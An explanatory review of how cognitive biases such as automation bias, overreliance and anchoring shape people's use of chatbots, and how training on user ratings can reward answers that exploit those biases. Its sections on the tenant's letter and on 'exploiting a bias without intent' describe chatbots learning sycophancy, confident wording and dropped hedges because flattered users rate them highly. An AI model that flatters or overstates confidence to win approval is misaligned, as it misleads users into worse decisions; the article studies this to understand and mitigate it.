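# Cognitive biases in people's dealings with chatbots, and how training on user feedback can exploit them

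## Cognitive biases, chatbots and learning from user feedback

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgement from a stated standard such as accuracy or consistency. People show these biases when they use chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer in ordinary language and run on large language models, neural networks trained on huge amounts of text. Users tend to trust a confident answer more than its accuracy warrants, stay close to the first figure they see, and prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. Companies use people's reactions to improve their chatbots, so an error of judgement that many users share can shape the answers that later users receive.

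### What counts as a cognitive bias

Much of the modern research on cognitive biases starts from the work of Tversky and Kahneman, two psychologists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they argued that people estimate probabilities and quantities with heuristics, rules of thumb that usually serve them well but sometimes lead to large errors in a predictable direction. They compared this to judging distance by eye. People rely partly on how sharp an object looks, which makes sense because distant objects look more blurred. But this rule makes them overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them on a clear day.

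In one of their experiments, participants read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from 100 professionals, and estimated the probability that each sketch described an engineer. One group was told that the 100 comprised 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other was told the reverse. Bayes' rule, which determines how much evidence should change a belief, implies that the odds on "engineer" should be (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.44, times as high in the first group, whatever the sketch contains. The two groups gave nearly the same answers. When a sketch contained no relevant information, both groups put the probability at 50 per cent, although without any sketch they correctly answered 70 and 30 per cent.

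An answer of 50 per cent is wrong only by the standard of Bayes' rule, and a researcher can claim any bias only against a stated standard. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, separate the everyday meaning of the word, an unfair preference, from the statistical one, a deviation that remains on average over many cases, which a single mistake cannot establish. The standard can be the true answer or a model of how someone reasoning well would answer on the same evidence, and a careless choice can make unbiased answers look biased. Their main example is unrealistic optimism, the finding that people rate their own risk of misfortune below the average person's. Hahn and Harris had shown earlier that perfectly rational respondents would produce the same pattern on the usual questionnaires, partly because the answer scales are coarse and small samples can miss the few people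 at high risk.

Researchers who study chatbot users can also mistake a sensible policy for a bias. Someone who accepts a wrong answer from a system that is right nineteen times in twenty may be following a sensible policy and having bad luck. Accepting wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting right output is underreliance. A user can always reduce one of these errors by making more of the other, just as a fire alarm that never misses a fire will also sound when there is none. The psychologist Tom Stafford uses the fire alarm example in *Good bias* to explain why every decision-maker has to lean towards one error or the other. Evidence of a bias therefore has to show that reliance depends on the wrong things, for instance that it rises with the length or tone of an answer while accuracy stays the same.

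For factual questions, the standard is the correct answer. For estimates, researchers can show different arbitrary numbers to different people and compare their estimates. Personal advice has no single correct answer, so researchers have to use weaker standards, such as the judgment of outside readers or what the person thinks of the advice after seeing its consequences.

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the biases they described to heuristics and ruled out wishful thinking as a cause, since some of the errors persisted even when participants earned rewards for correct answers. A liking for agreement, however, probably does have a motive. Today's definition of cognitive bias covers both, because it requires only a departure from a standard, whatever the cause. *Understanding, Mitigating, and Leveraging Cognitive Biases to Calibrate Trust* (Pareek, Boonprakong and colleagues, 2026) puts the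 number of documented biases at more than 180 and describes them as ordinary features of human thinking.

Several researchers expect chatbots to bring out such biases more strongly than earlier software did. Liu (2025), in *Bounded Minds, Generative Machines*, argues that mental shortcuts which normally help people can skew their judgement when they read fluent, personalised and confident text. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, argue that chatbot users base their trust on fluency, apparent empathy and speed, whereas operators of industrial automation learn to trust a machine through training and by watching it perform. Both are position papers with no new experiments, so they offer hypotheses about users more than evidence.

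### How developers make a chatbot

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, describe how a model is developed in stages. During pre-training, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples and adjust its weights, the strengths of its internal connections, whenever it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world but is not yet a useful assistant.

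Post-training turns the base model into a chatbot. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, each response receives a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores are based on human judgements. People compare two or more responses and mark the better one, and developers train a separate reward model on these preferences to predict human approval. They then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. For mathematics and computer code, an automatic check of whether the answer is right can replace human judgement.

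Developers also use written rules in training. In July 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described the post-training of its Claude Opus 5 model as aiming at the values set out in a document it calls a constitution. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a similar document called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company chooses reward signals by considering whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. The choice of signals and their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

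User approval is one of several training signals, and outsiders rarely know how much weight it gets. Training also doesn't take into account why a user gave a score. If one answer gets a high rating because it is right, and another gets the same rating because it sounds right, training makes the model more likely to produce answers like either one.

### Paid raters and end users

The human judgements come from paid raters and end users. Anthropic hires crowd workers through data-work platforms to choose between responses, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. Paid raters typically work from instructions and judge answers to questions they did not ask. End users judge answers to their own questions, know far more about their own situation, and bear the consequences. They have no instructions and no duty to check anything.

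In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) discussed the observation that language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong. They suggested that this authoritative wording may have fooled human raters into approving false answers, but they did not test this explanation.

User feedback can be explicit or implicit. Explicit feedback is a deliberate rating, usually a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. Implicit feedback is behaviour that a company treats as a rating, such as return visits, the length of a conversation, or which of two answers a user chooses. In its spring 2025 post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI confirms that it has used thumbs ratings to teach its models how to apply its written principles. OpenAI also tests candidate versions on a small share of users before release, and compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices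 and usage patterns. User reactions can therefore serve both as a reward during training and as a reason to release one version over another.

OpenAI may also train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, subject to their privacy settings and opt-outs, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI does not say there whether it uses ratings as a reward in training that model.

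Companies have good reason to collect this feedback. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI points out, and no test set covers everything people ask. One weakness is that users mostly rate an answer within seconds of reading it, so the ratings reflect first impressions rather than how the advice turned out.

### From one user's error to the next user's answer

Suppose a tenant has moved out of a flat and the landlord is keeping the deposit. The tenant pastes a furious draft letter into a chatbot and asks whether it is strong enough. The chatbot offers two answers. In the first, it calls the letter firm, fair and ready to send. In the second, it warns that the tenant admits in the third paragraph to painting the bedroom without permission, and suggests cutting that paragraph. The tenant, still angry, chooses the first answer, gives it a thumbs-up and sends the letter.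 A week later, the landlord replies and quotes the admission.

Five steps lead from this evening to somebody else's conversation:

1. A bias affects a judgement. The tenant likes agreement and mistakes the approving answer for the better one.
2. The judgement becomes a signal. The company's records now hold a choice and a thumbs-up, with no trace of the landlord's reply.
3. The signal becomes a reward. Along with a great many other ratings, it helps to determine which answers score well.
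4. The reward changes the model. Training makes approving answers to draft letters a little more likely.
5. The model meets the next user, who also has a draft letter, receives praise for it, and rates the praise.

Companies pool ratings from many users, so a single thumbs-up has almost no effect. Random errors largely cancel out, since one user may undervalue a warning while another overvalues one. Errors that most users make in the same direction do not cancel, however many ratings the company collects. Cognitive biases can produce these shared errors, which are also what statisticians mean by bias, so they matter more here than ordinary carelessness.

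Any step in this chain can also fail. Some users notice the third paragraph themselves. The company may ignore thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for this kind of question, or give more weight to a written rule against flattery. Evidence for one step is therefore not evidence for the others. A laboratory study may show that people prefer flattering answers without showing that any company trained on that preference, and a chatbot may flatter for reasons unrelated to user ratings.

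### Exploiting a bias without intent

Feedback has tuned a chatbot to exploit a bias if a behaviour persists because a user's error raised its score. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting it and without the model representing the user's psychology. In the tenant's case, the praise counts as exploitation if training preserved it because people who misjudged their own letters rated it highly.

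Carroll and colleagues examined how AI systems might manipulate people without their designers intending it, and sorted existing definitions of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Informally, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward during training. The stricter definition uses a causal diagram, in which a system has an incentive to influence something if a path runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. Two such paths run from the chatbot's answer to the tenant's rating. Along one, the answer improves the letter and the tenant rates the improvement. Along the other, which exploitation uses, the answer raises the tenant's opinion of the letter, and so the rating, without changing the letter.

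An incentive alone does not amount to exploitation, because the model may never learn to act on it if there is too little data, the training run is too short or the model's capacity is low. A model may also pick up flattery from novels and web pages in pre-training and produce it now and then. That is imitation, and it becomes exploitation only when feedback preserves or strengthens it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on the legal terms, similarly separates incidental manipulation from a systematic pattern that brings about an outcome, and uses intent to draw the line. As in Carroll and colleagues' paper, intent here means only that the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. Exploitation as defined above does not require even that. Carroll and colleagues add that talk of a system's intent does not relieve its designers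 of responsibility, and the same holds when the system has no intent.

Many definitions of manipulation also require secrecy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, reserves the term for covert steering towards an objective that is hidden from the user. Carroll and colleagues likewise think covertness is probably necessary, since a person who knows about an influence and agrees to it has been persuaded rather than manipulated. Exploiting a bias will often be covert, because a user who noticed the error would change the rating. But awareness does not always correct a bias. Tversky and Kahneman observed that psychologists who conduct selection interviews often remain confident in their predictions even when they know how poorly such interviews perform. Similarly, a user may know that a chatbot flatters and still reward it with high ratings.

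Designers usually craft "deceptive patterns", such as subscriptions that take one click to start but are hard to cancel, by hand to exploit users' biases. Gulati and Oliver compare chatbots to skilled salespeople whose goals the deploying organisation sets. Training on user feedback can produce a similar result without any designer choosing it. This difference becomes less clear once a company learns that flattery is raising its ratings and decides to keep it.

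Harmless adaptation to taste is at the other end. If users prefer short answers or metric units and training provides them, ratings rise because people are getting what they want. Influence on what a person believes can be welcome too. Carroll and colleagues mention software that learns in which order to set mathematics exercises, which has an incentive to change what students believe and would be useless without one. A practical test is whether users would stand by their rating if they understood what about the answer had led them to give it. Carroll and colleagues propose a similar test for recommender systems, asking people what influence they want and later whether they approve of the change, but the researchers concede that value judgements remain.

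High ratings for warm replies are hard to interpret because they only sometimes reflect a bias. Someone who describes a miserable day and wants comfort is not mistaken to rate a kind reply highly. But when someone asks about stopping a prescribed medicine, an equally kind reply may get a thumbs-up because it makes a bad plan feel like a good one.

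## Trusting a chatbot more than its accuracy warrants

People can reward a chatbot for accuracy only if they can tell when it is accurate. Often they can't, because they asked in order to learn something they didn't know. They then judge the answer by how it reads, or by how much they trust computers in general, and either can make a wrong answer look right.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in software that helps doctors make decisions, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Autopilots did not end crashes, partly because crews grew complacent and imperfect guidance impaired their decisions. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues, who argued from this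 history that an automated cue makes people less likely to look for other information or to work through all the information they have.

The bias produces errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In a tenth of cases this led to unnecessary drug treatment. An error of omission might occur when someone asks a chatbot which of their medicines interact, the list leaves out one dangerous pair, and the person takes both. Omissions are harder to count because every sentence in the chatbot's answer may be true.

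Expertise only partly protects people from trusting AI too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The researchers had simulated the AI system, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong so often, so these figures are a poor guide to how often radiologists err in practice. But the specialists did make mistakes that most of them would have avoided alone.

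### Measuring overreliance

Researchers usually measure overreliance as the share of a system's wrong answers that people accept. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. If a user accepts 15 of the 20 wrong answers, overreliance is 75 per cent. Underreliance is the share of right answers that the user rejects. If the user rejects 8 of the 80 right answers, underreliance is 10 per cent.

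| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot is right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Chatbot is wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |

A high overreliance rate does not by itself mean that someone is using the chatbot badly. The user in the table accepted 72 right answers and rejected 5 wrong ones, so even if they correct all 5 errors, they end up with only 77 right answers. A user who accepted everything would have an overreliance rate of 100 per cent but would end up with 80. Rejecting answers increases a user's total only if they correct more of the chatbot's errors than they discard of its right answers.

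The rate also includes agreement that the chatbot did not cause, since some people would have given the same wrong answer unaided. A good experiment therefore has a comparison group that works without the chatbot. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, cite a stricter definition. It counts a person as overreliant only if they follow a wrong suggestion and would have chosen better on their own.

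Surveys of trust cannot replace these measurements. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, an action. Someone in a hurry, for example, may use an answer they only half trust.

### Length, confident wording and other misleading cues

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on what makes people believe an answer. It compares a language model's confidence in its answers with people's confidence in the same answers. The researchers measured the model's confidence by the probability it assigned to the answer it chose. For short-answer trivia, they instead asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Chatbot users normally see neither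 probability. The researchers showed participants only the question and the model's written explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

The study had 301 participants, who judged 40 questions each. The answers came from three models that are now old: GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 on multiple-choice questions from school to professional level, and GPT-4o on trivia. To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the answers into bands by confidence and compared average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each band:

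ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in band m and N is the total. Suppose people give 60 answers a 90 per cent chance of being right, and 36 of them (60 per cent) are. They give another 40 answers a 50 per cent chance, and 20 are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.18. With all three models, people's confidence had a much larger error than the model's own confidence, and this difference is the calibration gap. On the multiple-choice questions, the gap arose mainly because people thought the models were more accurate than they were.

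The size of that overestimate depends on the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high, and the models got only 50 to 63 per cent of them right. Someone who had learned from daily use that chatbots are usually right would look overconfident on such a set. Another of their measures, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, largely avoids this problem because raising every estimate by the same amount doesn't change it. On this measure, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the participants' estimates scored between 0.59 and 0.60. So even people who were right about the models' average accuracy would have had little idea which answers to doubt.

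In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants were most confident in answers that began "I am sure", less confident in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and least confident in those that began "I am not sure". They were also more confident in answers with long explanations (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5) than in those with short ones (34 words). The results were 25 times as likely if length mattered as if it did not (a Bayes factor of 25). The extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence that gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. Raters who respond to length in the same way will also reward it in training.

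There is less evidence on fluency. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that people can mistake fluent and socially appropriate language for factual accuracy or expertise. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no direct test among the studies it reviewed. A test would need chatbot answers that differ only in fluency, but today's chatbots rarely write badly.

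*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Explanations help when they are correct, but most readers lack the knowledge to find the faulty step in an incorrect one, and giving reasons makes a wrong answer look better.

Links to sources can have a similar effect. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use the Copilot chatbot in Microsoft's web browser. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, but participants felt no need to check the citations. The sample was small and consisted of students, but a larger experiment had a similar result. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded every page that 199 people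 opened while answering questions with a chatbot that always gave its sources. The chatbot's own links accounted for only 1 per cent of the ordinary web pages they visited.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Several research teams have planted errors in a chatbot's answers to see how people respond. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half saw the recommendations unaltered, and half saw versions with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians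 Wrong*.

Reviewers who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the quality of the reasoning. The average score was 84.9 per cent with unaltered advice and 73.3 per cent with flawed advice, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial shows only that bad advice leads to worse diagnoses than good advice, which would be true of anyone who took advice at all. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals that also measured their accuracy without AI. Correct AI support helped them greatly, and wrong support pushed their accuracy well below what they achieved unaided.

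Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own judgement. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem while still deciding how to solve it. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants and used an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

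In experiments by Shaw and Nave, participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. They consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after errors. Another experiment added time pressure, and a third paid participants for correct answers and gave them feedback after every question. Both changes affected overall performance, but wrong answers from the chatbot still reduced accuracy. The effect was greater among people who trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less or scored lower on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

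These participants were either right or wrong, but in many real situations people can also say that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether a chatbot changes how often they do. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers picked details that online texts rarely mention, and the model behind their chatbot got almost every question wrong.

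In the first experiment, people without the chatbot declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6 per cent. A later experiment also measured confidence, which rose from 29.6 without the chatbot to 75.9 with it, while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 per cent. Other participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. With this incentive, people consulted the chatbot a little less and got 17 per cent of the questions right, compared with 33 per cent for people without the chatbot. When the advice appeared automatically and no money was at stake, people declined 1 per cent of the questions, compared with 35 per cent when there was no advice.

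Because people can look things up outside the laboratory, Yazan and colleagues gave their 199 participants a web search button next to the chatbot and let them use any other source. Everyone answered six multiple-choice questions, and the chatbot's suggested answer was right for three and wrong for three. Participants who generally trusted chatbots did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. Whether participants checked depended more on habit than on the question, as 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. They were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong.

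Opening more web pages did not make people more accurate. Yazan and colleagues suggest that participants often stopped as soon as one page agreed with the chatbot. Some questions were also hard to settle online because the researchers had chosen ones on which sources conflict. Their experiment had no group without a chatbot, but they summarise an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) that included one. Participants in that experiment answered medical questions and could search the web. Searching reduced blind agreement and improved accuracy, but people with AI still did worse overall than people without it.

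Half of Yazan and colleagues' participants used a friendlier chatbot, which added emojis and compliments to the same content. The friendlier style roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer. The estimated effect for right answers was almost as large but narrowly missed statistical significance. Friendliness may therefore make people agree more whether or not the answer is right, although the researchers present the effect as specific to wrong answers.

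### Rejecting good advice

People sometimes trust machines too little. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that people abandon simple algorithmic tools after seeing even minor mistakes, and judge the tool more harshly than they would a human adviser. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called this algorithm aversion. Other researchers have found algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. Which reaction people have depends partly on whether they see the task as objective or subjective, and whether they can overrule the algorithm.

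Anthis and colleagues ran an experiment with 577 people and a generative AI tool that draws diagrams. Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use it, with a prize of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The auction rules made it best to bid exactly what the chance was worth to them. Bids averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

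If the tool kept up the success rate people had seen, the chance was worth about 45, 35 and 25 cents in the three groups. By this rough benchmark, people in all three groups bid too little, most clearly when the tool was most reliable. They also reacted weakly to its record, lowering their bids by 6 cents when the value fell by 20. Part of the shortfall may be reasonable, since participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves and could lose money if it failed.

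Doctors may also fail to use good advice from a chatbot. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) compared physicians who could use a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, those with the model had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. It also reports that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians may have rejected correct suggestions or not known how to use the model well, but the scores don't show which.

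### When trust becomes a bias

Whether someone should accept an answer unchecked depends on how likely it is to be right, what a mistake would cost and how much effort checking takes. Suppose an answer is right with probability *p*, a mistake would cost *L*, and a check costs *c* and always reveals the mistake. Accepting the answer unchecked is the better policy when

(1 − *p*) × *L* < *c*

If a chatbot is right 95 per cent of the time and a mistake would cost £200, checking an answer is worthwhile only if the time and trouble are worth less than £10 to the user. Almost any check is worthwhile for the dose of a medicine, but hardly any is for a film's release date.

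Much of the deference in these experiments could be sensible by this standard. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the chatbot added 25 points when it was right and took away 15 when it was wrong, so people would gain from it on average if it were right more than 37.5 per cent of the time. Steyvers and colleagues' participants chose the model's answer in 82 per cent of cases. When they changed it, they were right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the model on the same questions, and most of them would have done better if they had always kept its answer.

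Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their results cannot reflect sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. That argument is conclusive if participants are judged against the true answer. It is less conclusive if they are judged by Hahn and Harris's other standard, which is how a person reasoning well would answer on the same evidence. Participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail, and someone who has found chatbots reliable has some reason to expect a good answer about a film.

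Trust is biased when it depends on anything other than *p*, *L* and *c*, and the effect of length is the clearest example. Another strong sign of bias is that wrong answers made people more confident, particularly in Shaw and Nave's experiment with feedback, where participants could see the chatbot's mistakes as they went along. The evidence on money is more mixed. People consulted the chatbot less when mistakes cost them money, as they should, but their accuracy still fell short of that of people without a chatbot.

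### Remedies in the interface

The most direct remedy is for the chatbot to state its uncertainty, for instance by beginning "I'm not sure, but...". Steyvers and colleagues found that people adjust their confidence to match such phrases. To estimate the effect of matching the wording to the model's own confidence, they selected from their existing data only the answers in which "not sure" went with low model confidence, "somewhat sure" with medium and "sure" with high. For these answers, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

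However, their own answers did not become more accurate. A warning that an answer may be wrong doesn't reveal the right one, and these participants mostly lacked the knowledge to work it out and had no opportunity to look it up. Stated uncertainty should be more useful to someone who can consult a doctor, search for a source or postpone the decision.

A chatbot's expressions of uncertainty also have to be accurate. Liu, Zhou and colleagues note that poor calibration undermines many attempts to express uncertainty. If a chatbot hedges on answers it gets right, people learn to ignore the hedge or to reject good advice. Marcoccia and colleagues describe language models as notoriously reluctant to admit uncertainty. They also tried their questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The three models often answered correctly, but all failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle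 a character drives in an Italian comedy.

Hedging may also be bad for business. Steyvers and colleagues asked people how likely an answer was to be right, but not which answer they preferred. If users prefer confident answers, a company that selects for approval will tend to remove the hedges.

The warning can also come from outside the chatbot. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. As in the earlier trial in Pakistan, ChatGPT's recommendations contained serious errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. For each recommendation, they saw a green, amber or red light and a score, which was the average rating from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6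 percentage points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is better evidence than the re-analysis by Steyvers and colleagues, because it comes from a randomised comparison and shows an improvement in the decisions themselves. The physicians also had the training to replace a doubtful diagnosis with a better one. But the trial tested the benchmark figure and the light together, so it cannot show which helped. Every recommendation needs ratings from three more models, and an error those models share could get a green light.

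Designers can also slow people down with cognitive forcing functions, steps that make users think before they accept an answer, such as deciding for themselves before they see the advice. According to Liu, Zhou and colleagues, these steps take extra mental effort and can push people into underreliance. In their own study, they planted false information in a chatbot's answers and recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 participants. People who let the errors through tended to skip the task instructions, copy whole passages and return to the chatbot repeatedly. Some of them hesitated and asked a follow-up question, then accepted the false answer. These results suggest that software could watch for such habits and interrupt only the people who need it, but the study found only that the habits accompany overreliance, and did not test an intervention.

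Training users is cheaper, but the physicians in Pakistan were misled despite 20 hours of training. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who knew more about how chatbots work did better when the chatbot was wrong, although they did not check its answers more often. People who consulted other AI tools were also more accurate, and the researchers suggest this as a strategy, but their data give it little support. Each person did no better on questions for which they consulted more AI sources than usual, so people who seek a second opinion may already be more accurate.

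## Anchoring on the chatbot's first answer and on its framing

People can reject a chatbot's answer and still be influenced by it. Suppose someone would have asked £40 for an old bicycle. A chatbot suggests £80, which they think is too much, so they advertise it for £60. Counting only the errors people accept would miss this effect on the price. Psychologists call it anchoring. A first number or suggestion can pull a person's later judgement towards it, even when it carries little information.

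### Two measures of anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the number 10, and 45 among people who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

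The anchoring index is the difference between the median estimates divided by the difference between the anchors:

Anchoring index = (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) calls anchoring one of the most robust and widely replicated findings in research on human decisions.

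The index compares groups. To follow one person, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance to the advice that the person moves:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

For the bicycle, this is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 0.5. The formula needs an initial estimate, so it doesn't work for someone who asks the chatbot before forming a view, as many users do.

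A weight of 0.5 is not necessarily a mistake. If the person's errors and the chatbot's errors are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate combination gives the advice a weight of

own² / (own² + advice²)

where "own" and "advice" are the typical sizes of the two errors. If the errors are equally large, the best weight is 0.5. If the chatbot's typical error is half the person's, the best weight is 0.8, and the seller should have moved further than £60.

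### Why a chatbot's figure is harder to classify

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes a later version of this account, in which a fast, automatic judgement relies heavily on the first piece of information and a slower, more effortful process may then correct it. Another explanation is that people selectively recall information that fits the anchor. Asking a bicycle's owner whether it could be worth £80 brings its good frame and new tyres to mind, and the owner is still thinking of them when naming a price.

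People may also take the number as information, because speakers usually have a reason for mentioning a figure. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people bring strong expectations to a conversation and draw conclusions from what the other party leaves unsaid. This would be a mistake with a number from a wheel of fortune, but it is often sensible with a chatbot's figure, since the model may have learned from many advertisements for similar bicycles. The final price therefore doesn't show whether the seller moved from £40 to £60 because of bias, a reasonable response to evidence, or both.

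Varying the order of the information gives a clearer test, because someone who reasons well should reach the same answer from the same facts and advice, whichever comes first. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports such a test, in which 289 people made eight numerical estimates and saw an ordinary anchor either before or after reading background information. It measures the anchor's pull by dividing the estimate's distance from the anchor by the true value's distance from the anchor, so a lower number means a stronger pull. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came second.

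The result fits selective recall better than a tendency to give most weight to whatever was read last, which would have produced the opposite result. A number that people see early can affect which facts they notice. The size of the difference is less certain, because the paper reports a standardised effect of 0.52, while its averages and standard deviations imply about 0.8.

### Seeing the chatbot's answer first or second

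There is little direct evidence that people anchor on chatbots, and much of the support for the idea comes from studies of older decision aids and ordinary anchors. In one such study, *Who Goes First?* (2022), veterinary radiologists read images with help from an AI system. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) cite it in *From Tool to Teammate* as finding an anchoring effect when the AI's conclusions came first.

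Everett and colleagues then tested the effect of order with a language model in a randomised trial. Seventy doctors worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. One group could use the model from the start. The other first answered using conventional resources, such as medical databases and web searches, then pasted the case and their answers into the model and could then revise their answers.

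Doctors who used the model from the start scored 85 per cent, and those who answered before using it scored 82 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). The group that used the model from the start scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

Anchoring may still be harmful. The model alone scored 87 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the doctors' unaided answers, so moving towards its answer usually helped. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show which order protects people better from bad advice. Some advice did do harm. Among the doctors who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after they consulted the model, and rose in 52.

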